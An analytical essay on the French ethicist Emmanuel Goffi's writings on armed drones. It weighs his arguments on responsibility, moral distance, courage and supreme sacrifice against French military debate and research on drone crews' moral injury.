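# Emmanuel Goffi on the ethics of armed drones and remote warfare

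## Goffi's career, the writings on drones and the French debate

Emmanuel Goffi is a French ethicist and former air force officer who wrote, mostly between 2009 and 2016, about what happens to military morality when technology changes how soldiers kill. Armed drones let crews attack people who cannot hit back. Goffi asked who is accountable for such a killing and what remains of a soldier's courage, and he also took a position on the American drone strikes of the period. He came to these questions from within the military, where he taught the law of war to French officer cadets years before France had armed drones.

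Goffi was born in Lausanne in 1971 and served 27 years in the French Air Force, according to Creative Destruction Lab's profile page, *Emmanuel Goffi*. E-International Relations' *Interview* covers Goffi's career up to 2016 in more detail. Goffi, then a captain, had lectured for five years at the French Air Force Academy on international relations, ethics and the law of armed conflict, and had then spent two years as an analyst at the Centre d'études stratégiques aérospatiales (CESA), the air force's strategic studies centre in Paris. By the time of the interview, Goffi had a doctorate from Sciences Po in Paris and was teaching political science at the University of Manitoba in Winnipeg, where Goffi was also a research fellow at the Centre for Defence and Security Studies. Goffi has since turned to the ethics of artificial intelligence and co-founded the Global AI Ethics Institute.

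Two influences from Goffi's time at university help explain his work on drones. The first was a seminar on ethics in international relations at Sciences Po, taught by Ariel Colonomos, who later supervised his doctorate. Goffi told E-International Relations that military life had encouraged a static view of the world, in which facts were accepted as truth. The seminar upset that view. The second influence was constructivism, the approach in political science that treats identities, norms and even threats as things people build together and then take for granted. A constructivist would ask, for example, who decided that soldiers must be brave, and when. Goffi treats most moral claims about drones the same way, which makes him hard to classify as for or against the weapon.

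### Armed drones and the rules of war

An armed drone is an aircraft that carries weapons and that a crew flies from the ground. In 2013 General Patrice Sauvé, CESA's director, gave much of an issue of the air force journal *Penser les ailes françaises* to drones. In it Major Mathieu Boireau, the staff officer in charge of France's own drone programme, explained that airmen were dropping the term "unmanned aerial vehicle" in favour of "remotely piloted aircraft" because it acknowledges the human role. The aircraft is one part of a system that also includes sensors, ground stations, radio links and the means to process sensor data. The French army's small tactical drones needed a direct line of sight to their station, which limited their range to about a hundred kilometres. A satellite link removes that limit, so a crew can fly the aircraft from another continent.

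"Unmanned" is also misleading because drones need crews. The Harfang, which the French Air Force flew when Goffi was writing, had a crew of three: one person flew it, a tactical coordinator directed the sensors and dealt with whoever had requested the mission, and an image analyst wrote up the intelligence. A liaison officer from the requesting unit could join them. According to Lieutenant-Colonel Christophe Fontaine, who commanded the Harfang squadron, pilots in the United States flew the American armed drones while others in or near the combat zone handled take-off, landing and maintenance.

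Unlike autonomous weapons, none of these machines selects its own targets. *Réflexions sur l'éthique de la guerre aérienne*, a French study of the ethics of air war, frames the choice about autonomy as whether to give up final human control before any lethal action. Its extreme case is a long-endurance drone that fires on someone whom a facial recognition system has picked out during a brief opening. Éric Germain, who worked on the ethics of drones at the defence ministry, reported that a French joint concept paper of 6 June 2012 had already addressed the place of the human in the decision to fire, and that France, like its allies, considered automating that decision undesirable. He found American texts vaguer on this point and thought their vagueness fed public fears.

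Most of the examples in Goffi's 2013 article are remotely piloted systems, although its terms "combat robots" and "robotised combat systems" can confuse readers by suggesting the facial recognition case. Goffi expected human control to last a long time, and he wrote that killer robots in the strict sense would need a separate article.

Three terms from law and military practice recur in the debate. The first, a targeted strike, is an attack meant to kill a particular person chosen in advance. In the usual sequence Fontaine described, a drone watches the person and the surroundings for days or even weeks, and political leaders, after taking legal and military advice, decide whether to put the person's name on a list. The pilot does not make that choice. Many drone attacks are not targeted strikes. A crew that fires to protect soldiers under attack on the ground may know only what the people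 it hits are doing at that moment.

The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, governs whom and what a force may attack in war, and how. Vie publique (2022), a French government publisher, lists the principles that bind French forces: necessity, humanity, proportionality and discrimination between combatants and non-combatants. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage, but it does not forbid every civilian death.

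*Jus ad bellum* covers when a state may resort to force at all. Calzolari and Phantanaboon, in *Homo Machina*, tie it to Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, which protects the territory of states against force, and Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence. A strike may respect every rule on how to fight and still be an unlawful use of force, for example if it kills a combatant and harms nobody else, but falls in a country that did not agree to it and that the attacker cannot justify entering in self-defence.

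### French drones before and after Goffi's texts

France was late to adopt armed drones. In 2001 it ordered the Harfang as a stopgap from the Israeli company IAI and the European firm Cassidian. The drone was based on IAI's Heron, and the French forces received it only in the summer of 2008. Boireau called the four aircraft prototypes, with different weights and performance, and conceded that their sensors were no longer good enough. Even so, the air force expected to keep them until 2017.

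The Harfang carried no weapons. It flew over Afghanistan, then over Libya in 2011, and from 17 January 2013 over Mali, where France had intervened against jihadist groups. In France it helped secure large public events. The French crews in Afghanistan lived on a base in the country, and Fontaine recalled regular rocket fire on their quarters, suicide bombers at the fence and roadside bombs on the way to Kabul. They flew the aircraft remotely but lived in the war zone, unlike the crews that critics of the American programme had in mind.

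Even unarmed, the Harfang drone contributed to killing. Captain Mickaël Aubout, an analyst at CESA, described the fighting in the Adrar des Ifoghas, a mountain range in northern Mali, where Harfangs and patrol aircraft found and marked targets, and helicopters and fighter jets destroyed them. A Harfang crew could therefore help kill someone and watch the death on a screen without having a weapon to fire. Arming the drone allows the crew to fire from the same ground station. For anyone who thinks that everyone involved in a strike shares moral responsibility for it, this is a smaller change than the public debate suggested.

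In 2013 France bought American Reapers to supplement its Harfangs. The Reaper can carry weapons, but France used its Reapers for surveillance at first, and Germain told a Paris audience in April 2013 that France had no armed drones. Florence Parly, the armed forces minister, announced in September 2017 that France would arm its Reapers. France carried out its first drone strikes in December 2019, in Mali.

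Goffi's main texts on drones appeared in 2013 and 2016, six years and nearly four years before a French crew first fired from one. They treat armed drones as weapons that the Americans use and the French may use later. Goffi could not yet judge French drone strikes or study French crews who had killed in them.

### The writings and their dates

Goffi's early work was about soldiers in general. In his master's thesis at the Institut d'études politiques in Aix-en-Provence, *La morale dans les armées françaises au XXIème siècle* (2009), he asked whether morality is an acceptable constraint on the French forces. He reworked the thesis into a book, *Les armées françaises face à la morale* (2011), which starts from the different positions of politicians and soldiers. Politicians decide on an intervention and often defend it in moral terms when legal arguments are not enough. Soldiers must carry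 out the mission irreproachably, even when its morality is doubtful. Goffi asks whether it is fair to make them bear the moral burden of a decision that the nation took. He was therefore already considering how responsibility is spread along a chain before he turned to drones.

In the same year, Goffi and Grégory Boutherin edited *Les conflits, le droit et l'Humain*, a collection on conflict and law. Goffi contributed a chapter on how well the law of armed conflict works as conflicts change.

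Goffi's writings on drones begin in 2013 with *Les drones aériens, passé, présent et avenir*, a volume of 706 pages and more than forty contributions that he coordinated with Colonel Sébastien Mazoyer, Lieutenant-Colonel Jérôme de Lespinois and others. The air force's research centre and CESA published it with the state publisher, La Documentation française. Goffi's own chapter is titled "Drones aériens de combat et morale" ("Combat drones and morality").

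The journal article has nearly the same title, so the two are easy to confuse. Goffi's *Robots de combat et morale* (2013), which has a subtitle about anticipating responsibility, fills ten pages of issue 29 of CESA's *Penser les ailes françaises* (2013). It draws on the philosophers Emmanuel Levinas, Hannah Arendt and Hans Jonas to argue that individuals and whole societies already share responsibility for how such weapons are used. The journal's online file shows 2025, the year it was uploaded, but the defence ministry's library catalogue dates the issue to 1 December 2013. That fits an editorial that mentions a parliamentary hearing "last October" and drone workshops "last spring". Goffi probably wrote the text some months earlier, since it discusses a meeting of experts in Florence on 23 February 2013 and refers to a forthcoming report on lethal robots, which Christof Heyns, a United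 Nations special rapporteur, presented in May.

In a third piece from 2013, Goffi wrote about military culture rather than drones. The essay, "Expression libre", appeared in *Courage !*, an issue of the French army's journal *Inflexions* on bravery in all its forms. He argued that this culture weighs on soldiers' minds just when they most need new ideas, and that thinking freely takes courage in an institution built on submission to authority. Yet the institution had treated him rather well. General Denis Mercier, who became chief of staff of the air force, wrote the prefaces to both the 2011 book and the drone volume.

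In 2005, France added acceptance of the supreme sacrifice, death for one's country, to the statute that governs military personnel. Goffi responded to this change in his doctoral thesis, *Supreme sacrifice, a critical approach of the construction of a myth* (2015). He argued that the law should not impose such a sacrifice, using French officers and the war in Afghanistan as his case.

The interview came last. *Drone Warfare*, E-International Relations' list of its pieces on the subject, lists it under 21 February 2016. It covers the most ground, from sacrifice to the American drone programme, and Goffi speaks most freely in it. It is also weaker evidence of considered argument than the article, since a person can assert a view briefly in an interview without arguing for it. Where the two differ, the interview shows his position by 2016, but his reasoning is in the article.

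### The argument in France in 2013

The issue that carried Goffi's article grew out of a day of workshops at CESA on 9 April 2013. AUSY, a consultancy, had spent the previous year studying drones for the defence ministry with two academics, the lawyer Xavier Latour and the political scientist Jean-Jacques Roche. Colonel Olivier Erschens, who opened the day, said the study was meant to consider how France might use drones in the light of American, British and Israeli experience, and to recommend ways of using them for military and civil tasks. He also raised Goffi's question of who, from designer to theatre commander, would answer for a strike that killed civilians or friendly troops.

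The speakers had different concerns. Latour worried that drones, being discreet and capable, tempt governments to get around the law. Roche was concerned mostly with public opinion. Online videos showed operators applauding as a car exploded thousands of kilometres away, and he wanted a code of conduct to prevent such scenes before they turned the French public against the technology. One can object that the applause is a moral problem even when nobody films it. Germain came closer to this view, insisting that ethics could not be reduced to a communications plan. He warned that France could go wrong either by importing the American quarrel over Barack Obama's "drone war" wholesale or by learning nothing from it.

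Fontaine argued for arming French drones. He thought much of the press coverage of drones was urban legend or disinformation, and he compared them with artillery, cruise missiles and submarines, which also kill at a distance without provoking the same outcry. He wrote that having armed drones in Afghanistan would not have turned his crews into assassins. As commander of the squadron that would fly the armed drones, he knew the work better than anyone else in the issue and had the most direct interest in the answer.

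Goffi and Fontaine agreed that a weapon is neither moral nor immoral. For Fontaine, this largely answered the objection to drones and shifted attention to the politicians who give the orders and to parliament's power to check them. Goffi thought it raised harder questions. If the machine is not to blame, then people are, and one has to ask who develops, builds and buys it, who decides to use it and who uses it, and why in each case. An officer looking for guidance might fairly have found this insufficient, because Goffi also refused to give a verdict. He held that moral philosophy can justify anything and should equip people to make informed decisions.

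The tone was harsher outside the armed forces. The same year, the philosopher Grégoire Chamayou published *Théorie du drone*, a book attacking the weapon, which became a standard reference in the French debate. *La guerre des irresponsables*, an essay written in response, looks for the moral reason behind the revulsion that Chamayou's descriptions arouse. It argues that a lack of accuracy cannot fully explain this revulsion, because drone attacks would probably still repel people even if they spared more civilians than other weapons do, which the essay says is far from the case.

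## Who is responsible for killing at a distance

A drone strike may repel people even when it kills only the intended person. One likely reason is that they suspect nobody involved has to feel like a killer. Goffi addressed that suspicion in "Robots de combat et morale", his article in the drone issue that Sauvé published. He argues that people must answer for what weapons do because people design, buy and fire them. He also thinks distance weakens a crew's sense that it is attacking fellow human beings, which makes the crew readier to kill. This psychological argument is weaker than the argument about accountability, which mostly doesn't depend on it.

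### Why a weapon cannot take the blame

Goffi begins by setting the law aside. He complains that writers on military robots mix up moral and legal questions, singling out the roboticist Ronald Arkin and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Law, in his account, is a fixed, written solution to a defined problem. He wants moral philosophy to inform decisions, but his reason still involves the law, because he wants people to be able to say later who was responsible if somebody commits an illegal act.

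Goffi argues that weapons are morally neutral because the word "moral" originally referred to people's customs and conduct, and objects have neither. But people choose the purpose a weapon serves, and others can judge that choice. He likewise treats war as an instrument whose aims can be just or unjust.

Goffi therefore disagrees with the philosopher Peter Asaro, who wrote that technology, like military force in general, can be just or unjust depending on the circumstances. Goffi objects that if the technology itself can be unjust, its user can shift the blame onto it. Someone who sets off a roadside bomb with a mobile phone could plead that the phone made this possible and that using it was therefore legitimate. Some drivers already blame their speeding on what the car can do in the same way.

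Goffi's objection is a little unfair to Asaro. "Circumstances" surely include what people do with the technology, and Goffi himself allows on his opening page that technology can be moral or immoral depending on the situation, the period and the culture. He needs a narrower claim, that a machine can never relieve a person of blame. This also fits better with the rest of the article, where he accepts that a computer interface can dull a user's conscience. Such an interface is hardly neutral in its effects, but the people who designed and chose it, rather than the interface itself, can be held responsible for them.

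An invented strike can illustrate Goffi's five questions about who develops, builds, buys, orders and uses the weapon. A government has sent forces to help a neighbouring country against an armed group, and its intelligence service suspects a man of organising roadside bombings. A drone crew watches his house for nine days. On the tenth day he drives off, apparently alone, and the crew fires, killing him and a boy who was asleep on the back seat.

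Fontaine wrote in Sauvé's issue that political leaders choose the names on the target list, and that covert operations work the same way, although their legal basis is less clear. In the invented case, then, a minister rather than the pilot chose the man, but the minister did not choose the moment. The crew judged that the man was alone, and Goffi's question about who uses the weapon, and why, applies to them.

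His other three questions concern people who had never heard of the man. Engineers developed a camera that could not show a child lying down in a car. A manufacturer built it knowing its limits. Officials bought the aircraft, perhaps only for surveillance, as France did with its first Reapers, and someone later decided to arm it. Answering the questions identifies these people and their reasons but does not establish who is most to blame, and an inquiry might still find that the boy's death was an accident for which nobody deserves punishment.

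### From distance to readiness to kill

Goffi's psychological argument starts with the physical distance between a crew and the person it attacks through a screen, thousands of kilometres away. He argues that this creates moral distance, a weakened sense that the person on the screen is a fellow human being. He states as fact that moral distance leads to loss of responsibility, meaning that the crew stops regarding the killing as its own act to answer for. He then claims that people who do not feel answerable shoot more readily, but he puts this in the French conditional, which marks a claim as uncertain or reported. He extends this last step to governments, which may resort to force more easily when their own soldiers run no risk.

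He cites three main supports. One is Dave Grossman's book *On Killing*, which argues that people have a strong resistance to killing and that distance makes it easier to overcome. A second is the "moral buffer", the engineer Mary Cummings's term for a computer interface that separates people from the moral weight of what they do. Arseneau (2016), in *Au-delà du détachement cognitif et de la déresponsabilisation morale*, a thesis at the University of Ottawa, sets out five sources of this buffer in Cummings's work:

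- physical distance from the victim;
- emotional distance, which a screen adds by turning a person into a symbol;
- remoteness from the consequences of one's act;
- not seeing the victim suffer;
- a habit of treating the computer as partly responsible.

For the last of these, Cummings drew on a 1997 study by Friedman and Millet. Most of the computing students they questioned held the computer partly to blame for errors, although they knew it only followed people's instructions. If that result holds for weapons, Goffi's worry about the bomber who blames the phone reflects how people actually think.

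Goffi's third supporting point is the "PlayStation mentality", the fear that crews will kill as if they were playing a game. The phrase comes from a 2010 report by Chris Cole, Mary Dobbing and Amy Hailwood for the Fellowship of Reconciliation, a Christian peace organisation. Goffi adds that war games and simulators contribute to a slow loss of responsibility well beyond the armed forces.

Goffi connects this to the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who located the origin of responsibility in the encounter with another person's face. For Levinas, the face makes killing that person morally impossible, though it remains physically possible. *Drones, Distance, and Death*, a chapter on whether distance matters morally, explains the face as the other's "living presence", not just their features, and says this presence makes a demand on whoever meets it. Goffi infers that remote weapons hinder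 this encounter by keeping the target anonymous.

Goffi writes that there is little point in trying to settle the debate about distance, because the two sides are so far apart, often for non-scientific reasons. A page later he calls it hard to dispute that physical distance creates moral distance, so it is hard to say how sure he was of the link. Between these statements he makes a more cautious argument. Nobody can rule out the risk that crews will lose their sense of responsibility, so everyone who helps develop or use the weapon is already answerable for that risk, and no one will be able to say "I did not know". This argument depends only on the danger being possible. His claim that physical distance creates moral distance needs evidence, and much of the evidence since 2013 counts against it.

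### What drone crews see

Goffi's article leaves out the drone's camera, although a few pages earlier in the same issue Fontaine had described crews watching a target for days or weeks. Grossman wrote before armed drones existed, and Cummings's example of killing at a distance was the long-range missile, whose user sees nothing of the victim. Arseneau points out that their conclusions don't automatically apply to a crew with a live video feed. Arseneau quotes a pilot who had once dropped bombs from the air with no idea whom they hit. When flying drones, the pilot could see men playing with their children and, after the strike, the bodies and the women weeping. According to *The War You Never Leave* (2025), crews have to keep watching the target after a strike as people carry the survivors away.

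The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, on whom Arseneau relies heavily, argues that watching a target for a long time lets a crew build up a story about the person and so feel closer to them. A crew that fires at someone who has just appeared near a patrol may have only minutes to watch, and the person stays as anonymous as Goffi feared. Goffi's claim about moral distance is therefore more plausible for strikes in support of troops than for the targeted strikes that dominated the public debate. *The Distance Paradox*, a study of Reaper crews in a Royal Air Force journal, notes that snipers, special forces and fast-jet crews have experienced a similar closeness to their targets.

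Watching someone is also less than meeting them. Williams (2015), in *Distant intimacy*, accepts that drones partly restore the target's face, but only in one direction, since the operator learns about the target's life and witnesses the death while the target learns nothing about the operator. A person on the screen cannot plead, surrender or look back. If Levinas's face is a presence that makes demands, a video feed conveys little of it, even though it gives the crew a good deal of information. One American colonel, quoted in *Drones, Distance, and Death*, described seeing parents with their children and waiting until the women and children had gone. The hair on the colonel's neck stood up before firing, as it had in an F-16, but the colonel reported no emotional attachment to the enemy. Goffi can fairly use Levinas here, though the same objection applies with more force to a bomber pilot,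 who sees no one.

### What the killing does to them

Many drone operators who have spoken publicly say that killing troubles them, which would be surprising if crews had stopped regarding the killing as theirs. Enemark, in *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury*, cites Scott Swanson, who fired a missile from a drone over Afghanistan in October 2001 and could still picture the victim's body in the air 13 years later. Brandon Bryant, a sensor operator from 2007 to 2011, preferred to call his condition moral injury rather than post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Moral injury is the harm people suffer when they do or witness something that violates their deepest beliefs about right conduct. It can follow a lawful killing and does not require physical danger. Operators who speak to journalists are a small, self-selected group, so their accounts show that moral injury occurs but don't establish how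 common it is.

Better evidence came in August 2026 from US Air Force psychologists. In *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 380 people who work with remotely piloted aircraft. They asked about 16 kinds of combat event the respondents had experienced remotely, support from colleagues and leaders, and moral injury. Exposure to these events was about twice as strongly linked to moral injury as social support was. The link was especially strong for events that involved noncombatants or made the person feel responsible.

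That is awkward for Goffi, because people who had lost their sense of responsibility should not suffer most from events for which they feel responsible. But these events were most closely associated with the feeling of having witnessed a wrong rather than committed one. A crew member who felt nothing would also score low on the questionnaire, and Colon Rivera and colleagues suggest that the people with the worst experiences may already have left the job.

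Figures for PTSD vary with the population and the method. Enemark cites a survey of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators in which 4.3 per cent had symptoms of the disorder, compared with 10 to 18 per cent of troops returning from deployment. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, report an American study that found PTSD in 8.2 per cent of US Army drone operators within 24 months. Their review inconsistently puts operators below combat troops in one place and level with or above some of them in another. Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016), in *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, tested 41 Israeli operators, 78 per cent of whom had viewed battlefield scenes, and found average depression and anxiety scores significantly below the diagnostic thresholds.

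The true rates could be higher. Military records put PTSD among drone operators below 1 per cent, according to *The War You Never Leave*, while 4.3 per cent reported symptoms in the survey. Shame may explain part of that gap. Molenkamp, Weerdesteijn and Smeulers, in *A Playstation Mentality to Killing*, an exploratory study with 11 interviews, warn that the image of drone work as a video game could increase the stigma attached to psychological problems. The final draft of the American annual defence bill required the Pentagon to measure PTSD, burnout and moral injury among operators and analysts, according to DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025). Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026) cites a 2023 literature review that found more psychiatric symptoms in remote crews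 than in the crews of conventional aircraft.

These studies recorded crews' distress, usually long after the event, but did not measure how readily they fire. A person can shoot too easily and regret it for years. A lack of distress also does not prove that someone has lost the sense of responsibility. Nine experienced Ukrainian pilots interviewed for Kyiv Post's *World’s Best Combat Drone Pilots* (2026) said they sleep well and regard their hits as necessary defence. They may accept full responsibility for the killing and think it right. This research therefore neither confirms nor refutes Goffi's last step, from loss of responsibility to readiness to kill. Testing it would require comparing the decisions of remote crews with those of pilots in cockpits who faced similar targets under similar rules.

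### The Ottawa thesis and the video game

Arseneau disputes the video-game comparison most directly and names Goffi as one of its defenders. Arseneau quotes a passage from the 2013 chapter in which Goffi wrote that exposure to violence through television, and especially video games, leaves a doubt about whether young soldiers can properly tell the virtual from the real. Arseneau also attributes a stronger claim to him, that the likeness to games leads operators to confuse the two.

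Arseneau replies that operating a drone differs from playing a game in almost every important respect. Players can pause, start again and easily spot enemies designed to stand out, while a drone crew has to pick people out on an imperfect image, hand over the watch without a break and live with its mistakes. Cameras record everything, lawyers and commanders review the strike beforehand, and more than a hundred people may support the operation. Arseneau also cites clinical studies in which 3 to 5 per cent of operators had PTSD and 29 per cent had burnout.

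The comparison of the two activities is persuasive, but the burnout figure adds little. Arseneau attributes the burnout mainly to overwork, irregular hours and the strain on family life, which could exhaust someone who cared nothing about the people on the screen. Arseneau also concedes that some operators may be indifferent to killing, and that distance will always leave some moral buffer between the user of a remote weapon and the target.

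If a hundred people are involved and a pilot has almost no freedom to act alone, the pilot is unlikely to behave like a trigger-happy gamer. But when everyone contributes a small part, everyone can also think that somebody else did the killing. *Drones, Distance, and Death* suggests that operators may come to see themselves as functionaries with a job to do. It adds that this could make a mistake harder on the crew, who would feel that they had followed other people's judgment and yet ended an innocent life themselves.

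### Responsibility without the psychology

Goffi answers the functionary with Hannah Arendt, who rejected the defence that one was only a cog in a machine. She held that even the smallest cog is morally and legally responsible, in light of the person's role and the setting of the wrong. Arendt was writing about dictatorship, but Goffi argues that her conclusion holds even more firmly in a democracy, where citizens are supposed to take part in public decisions. He also takes from her the idea of political responsibility, by which a government answers for what its predecessors did and a nation for its past. He wants individual and political responsibility to apply together, so that individuals cannot hide in the group and the group cannot shift its guilt onto a scapegoat, such as the pilot who happened to fire.

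Goffi takes his test for responsibility from Hans Jonas, a German philosopher of technology. The act must affect the world, the agent must control the act, and its consequences must be foreseeable within certain limits. Goffi finds all three conditions met, because combat robots already change how wars go, people will control them for a long time yet, and at least some of their effects are predictable. This is convincing for a state or a defence ministry, but less so for an image analyst whose report is one of many that reach a minister, since the analyst controls very little of what follows. Arendt's attention to roles helps here, because it lets us hold the analyst responsible for the report and the minister for the decision. Jonas also extended responsibility to future generations and to humanity as a whole, from which Goffi concludes that a country should not judge these weapons only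 by what they do for its own people.

If Goffi was wrong about the psychology, and drone crews feel each killing as keenly as a soldier with a bayonet, he would lose his reason for expecting them to be reckless and much of his reason for treating drones differently from artillery. The rest of the case would be unaffected, because neither Arendt's cog nor Jonas's conditions depend on what a pilot feels. A government that orders crews to watch people closely and then kill them can now also foresee that some of the crew will suffer moral injury. "I did not know" would be a poor excuse for that harm too, and the government has to answer for it. Enemark regards this risk as an additional ethical reason to restrain drone violence.

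Goffi says much less about how to divide responsibility among those who share it. Under Arendt's test, the minister who put the man on the list would presumably bear more of it than the engineer who designed the camera. But Goffi also holds that every citizen shares in the government's decisions through the social contract. A voter who opposed buying the drones would then be partly responsible for the boy on the back seat, and Goffi does not explain what that voter should have done.

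## Courage and sacrifice when the attacker is safe

A drone crew can accept full responsibility for killing someone without having run any risk. In his 2016 interview with E-International Relations, Goffi argued that armed drones remove the danger on which soldiers have built their identity. His argument describes how soldiers see themselves and leaves open whether riskless killing is wrong. He said much less about that question than other writers on drones.

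### The warrior and the fear of death

According to Goffi, soldiers see themselves above all as warriors, who fight for a community at the risk of death. Courage is their chief virtue because it means mastering the fear of dying, so it requires something to fear. If a government moves its fighters out of danger, their fear fades or disappears, and they no longer need courage and lose what Goffi calls "the very essence of their identity".

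He thinks this picture of the warrior is very old, and draws on *The Western Way of War* by Victor Davis Hanson, a historian of ancient Greece. The book describes the hoplites, Greek foot soldiers who fought at arm's length with shield and spear in a tight formation called the phalanx. Goffi takes from Hanson the idea that Western forces still cling to an idealised version of this fight. Drone crews hardly fight at all by that standard, which Goffi says he also saw in the French forces during his own years of service.

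A 2013 dispute in the United States suggests that Goffi was right about the attitude. Leon Panetta, then defence secretary, announced a Distinguished Warfare Medal for drone operators that would have ranked above the Bronze Star and the Purple Heart, which is given to soldiers wounded by the enemy. The Pentagon cancelled it within months. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow, whose work Goffi mentions in the interview, infers in *Drones, courage, and military culture* (2015) that the medal's opponents did not believe drone operators were really at war.

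Goffi is critical of the ideal, though his argument about lost identity can sound like a lament. He blames the ideal for bad strategy, because soldiers who think in terms of traditional war look for answers in old conflicts, a habit he calls the "copy-paste syndrome". In Afghanistan, he says, Western forces borrowed from France's war in Algeria, and American officers had to watch the film *The Battle of Algiers* before they deployed. He is equally impatient with people who call remote killing unethical because it falls short of traditional standards. In his view, they are unable to think about war afresh.

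### Why Goffi calls supreme sacrifice a myth

Goffi uses "myth" to mean a belief, which people have built up over centuries, that one should accept death to defend something above any individual life, such as God, a king or the nation. He does not deny that soldiers die for their countries. The myth also assumed a kind of gentlemen's agreement between the two sides, which gave the cruelty of traditional war a meaning.

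Goffi begins his doctoral thesis by asking why legislators needed to write dying for the nation into the military statute in 2005 if it is the essence of soldiering. He answers that sacrifice is first of all a religious and economic practice. It depends on something higher to die for and on the recognition the community gives in return, which is presumably why he calls it economic. He argues that a state cannot demand the sacrifice where these are missing.

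In the interview he says that the first condition no longer holds in France, where many people have stopped regarding the nation as worth dying for. He offers no evidence for this broad claim about public feeling. He argues more convincingly that a terrorist group such as Daesh, the self-styled Islamic State, does not threaten France's survival as clearly as an invading army would. Leaders therefore have to persuade soldiers that the fight is a matter of life and death for the country, and Goffi thinks their efforts too often turn into propaganda. In the thesis he applies this to Afghanistan, arguing that French leaders misleadingly presented the intervention as a war justified by the terrorist threat to liberal democracies.

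He adds in the interview that drones "operated by civilians" are valuable against terrorists. He does not elaborate, but the remark fits the rest of his view, since civilian operators have not promised to die for others and have no identity as warriors to lose.

Despite Goffi's objection, France's defence code still requires a spirit of sacrifice that may extend to the supreme sacrifice "in all circumstances". The chair of an Assemblée nationale committee quoted this requirement in the 2025–26 session, when the committee heard General François Lecointre, a former chief of the defence staff, as part of a series on what sets military service apart. The chair had just paid tribute to Corporal Jimmy Gosselin, who had died in French Guiana on an operation against illegal gold mining. Illegal miners threaten the survival of France even less than the Taliban did, so Goffi's objection would apply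 even more strongly to that operation. A defender of the code could reply that an army cannot let each soldier decide which missions are worth dying for.

Some in the French army share Goffi's sense that the ideal is weakening. A paper from the army's doctrine centre, CDEC (2023), warns that talking too much about protective technology may lead the public to see a soldier's death as the result of an operational mistake, rather than as a risk that comes with sending forces to fight. The paper treats this as a danger to the nation's will to defend itself, while Goffi would more likely see it as a myth losing its influence.

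### Does the right to kill depend on risk?

A soldier's self-image cannot settle whether killing from safety is permissible. The American legal scholar Paul Kahn gave the best-known argument against it in "The Paradox of Riskless Warfare" (2002), written after NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without losing anyone in combat. Kahn starts from the premise that most soldiers on either side have done nothing to deserve death. They may still kill one another as a form of self-defence, because each threatens the other. If one side can kill without risk to itself, he argues, its soldiers are no longer defending themselves and lose that permission. Their work then resembles policing, and police need a reason to shoot that concerns the particular person, not just the uniform that person wears.

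Commanders ought to protect their own troops, but the better they do so, the closer they come to losing the moral basis for killing enemy troops.

Bradley Strawser, an American philosopher, came to nearly the opposite conclusion in "Moral Predators" (2010). He argues that nobody should order another person to take a potentially lethal risk without a strong reason. If a mission is just and a drone can do it as well as a crewed aircraft, a commander who sends the crewed aircraft endangers a pilot needlessly. We would say the same of an officer who made someone defuse a bomb by hand when a suitable robot was available. The duty to use a drone does not make an unjust strike acceptable, and it lapses if the drone is worse at telling civilians from fighters. The risk of moral injury to the crew should count too.

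Kahn and Strawser are partly answering different questions. Strawser assumes that the attacker is entitled to kill and asks how much danger the attacker must accept, while Kahn asks where that entitlement comes from. They disagree directly about the ordinary enemy conscript. Strawser thinks a soldier with a just cause doesn't owe the conscript a fair fight, while Kahn thinks the conscript is a legitimate target only while the two sides endanger each other.

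Goffi does not commit himself to either view. He calls sacrifice a myth, but this does not contradict Kahn's argument about killing, which requires only that soldiers be in danger, not that they accept death for a higher cause. Someone who thought patriotism an illusion could agree with every step. Goffi is further from Kahn's separate work on political sacrifice. Goldoni (2023), in *Beyond Victimization*, defends that work's lasting relevance to constitutional thought, whereas Goffi thinks the French nation has largely lost the standing to ask for such a sacrifice.

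Goffi comes closest to Kahn's essay when he grants that the people whom American drones target have a legitimate complaint about the asymmetry, but he presents this as one perspective among others. His thesis partly supports Strawser. If a state cannot demand that soldiers die in a war like Afghanistan, it is hard to see what is wrong with keeping them safe there. But Goffi never says, as Strawser does, that a commander must keep the crew out of danger whenever possible.

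### French crews within the enemy's reach

In Sauvé's issue, Lieutenant-Colonel Fontaine, the drone squadron commander, states in a heading that "Indirect combat is moral". He is replying to people who say that soldiers should expose themselves enough to give the enemy a chance. He asks whether French infantrymen in the First World War should have kept running across open ground in red trousers to compensate the German machine-gunners for French superiority in the air. He cites Sun Tzu, for whom the best general wins without fighting, and suspects that the chivalrous ethic critics appeal to never existed outside the novels of Cervantes. Unlike Goffi, he does not question the idea of the supreme sacrifice. He argues that few people in an individualistic society still volunteer to make it, and that a healthy society tries to limit its losses among them.

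The trousers example is a good argument against the rule that every soldier must give every opponent a chance, but Kahn does not need that rule. He accepts that armies try to catch each other at a disadvantage, and he does not object to ambushes in a war where both sides take losses. In the First World War, everyone at the front was at risk.

Fontaine also replies that his own crews lived under rocket fire in Afghanistan. This reply is more relevant than his first, because the Taliban could reach the people who were watching them. But the two are hard to reconcile, since the rocket fire does not matter if a soldier's exposure has no moral weight.

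The rockets have some bearing on Kahn's question and much less on Goffi's. They show that French crews lived in danger, but not that flying a drone takes courage, because a cook on the same base ran the same risk.

*Not so remote drone warfare* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2021) reports that the French government chose to keep its drone crews abroad, at Bagram in Afghanistan from 2009 to 2012 and at Niamey in Niger from 2013. The air force successfully tested flying its drones from a distance by satellite in 2014, but France decided against it. Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, who then directed the defence ministry's strategic research institute, attributes this partly to a military ethic that treats contact with the enemy as the highest standard of courage. He quotes an army chief who feared that soldiers fighting entirely from safety would become "technicians of death". A former fighter pilot who was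 flying Reapers in the Sahel told him that, because he was in theatre, he did not feel he was waging remote war.

This is good evidence for Goffi's description of French military culture, but it complicates his prediction that technology would strip soldiers of their identity, because here the military's self-image helped decide where the crews would sit. Strawser would want to know what the extra danger achieved. Closer cooperation with ground troops might justify it. Protecting an image of the soldier would be a poor reason to put anyone within rocket range, and Goffi could not easily defend it either, since he calls that image a myth.

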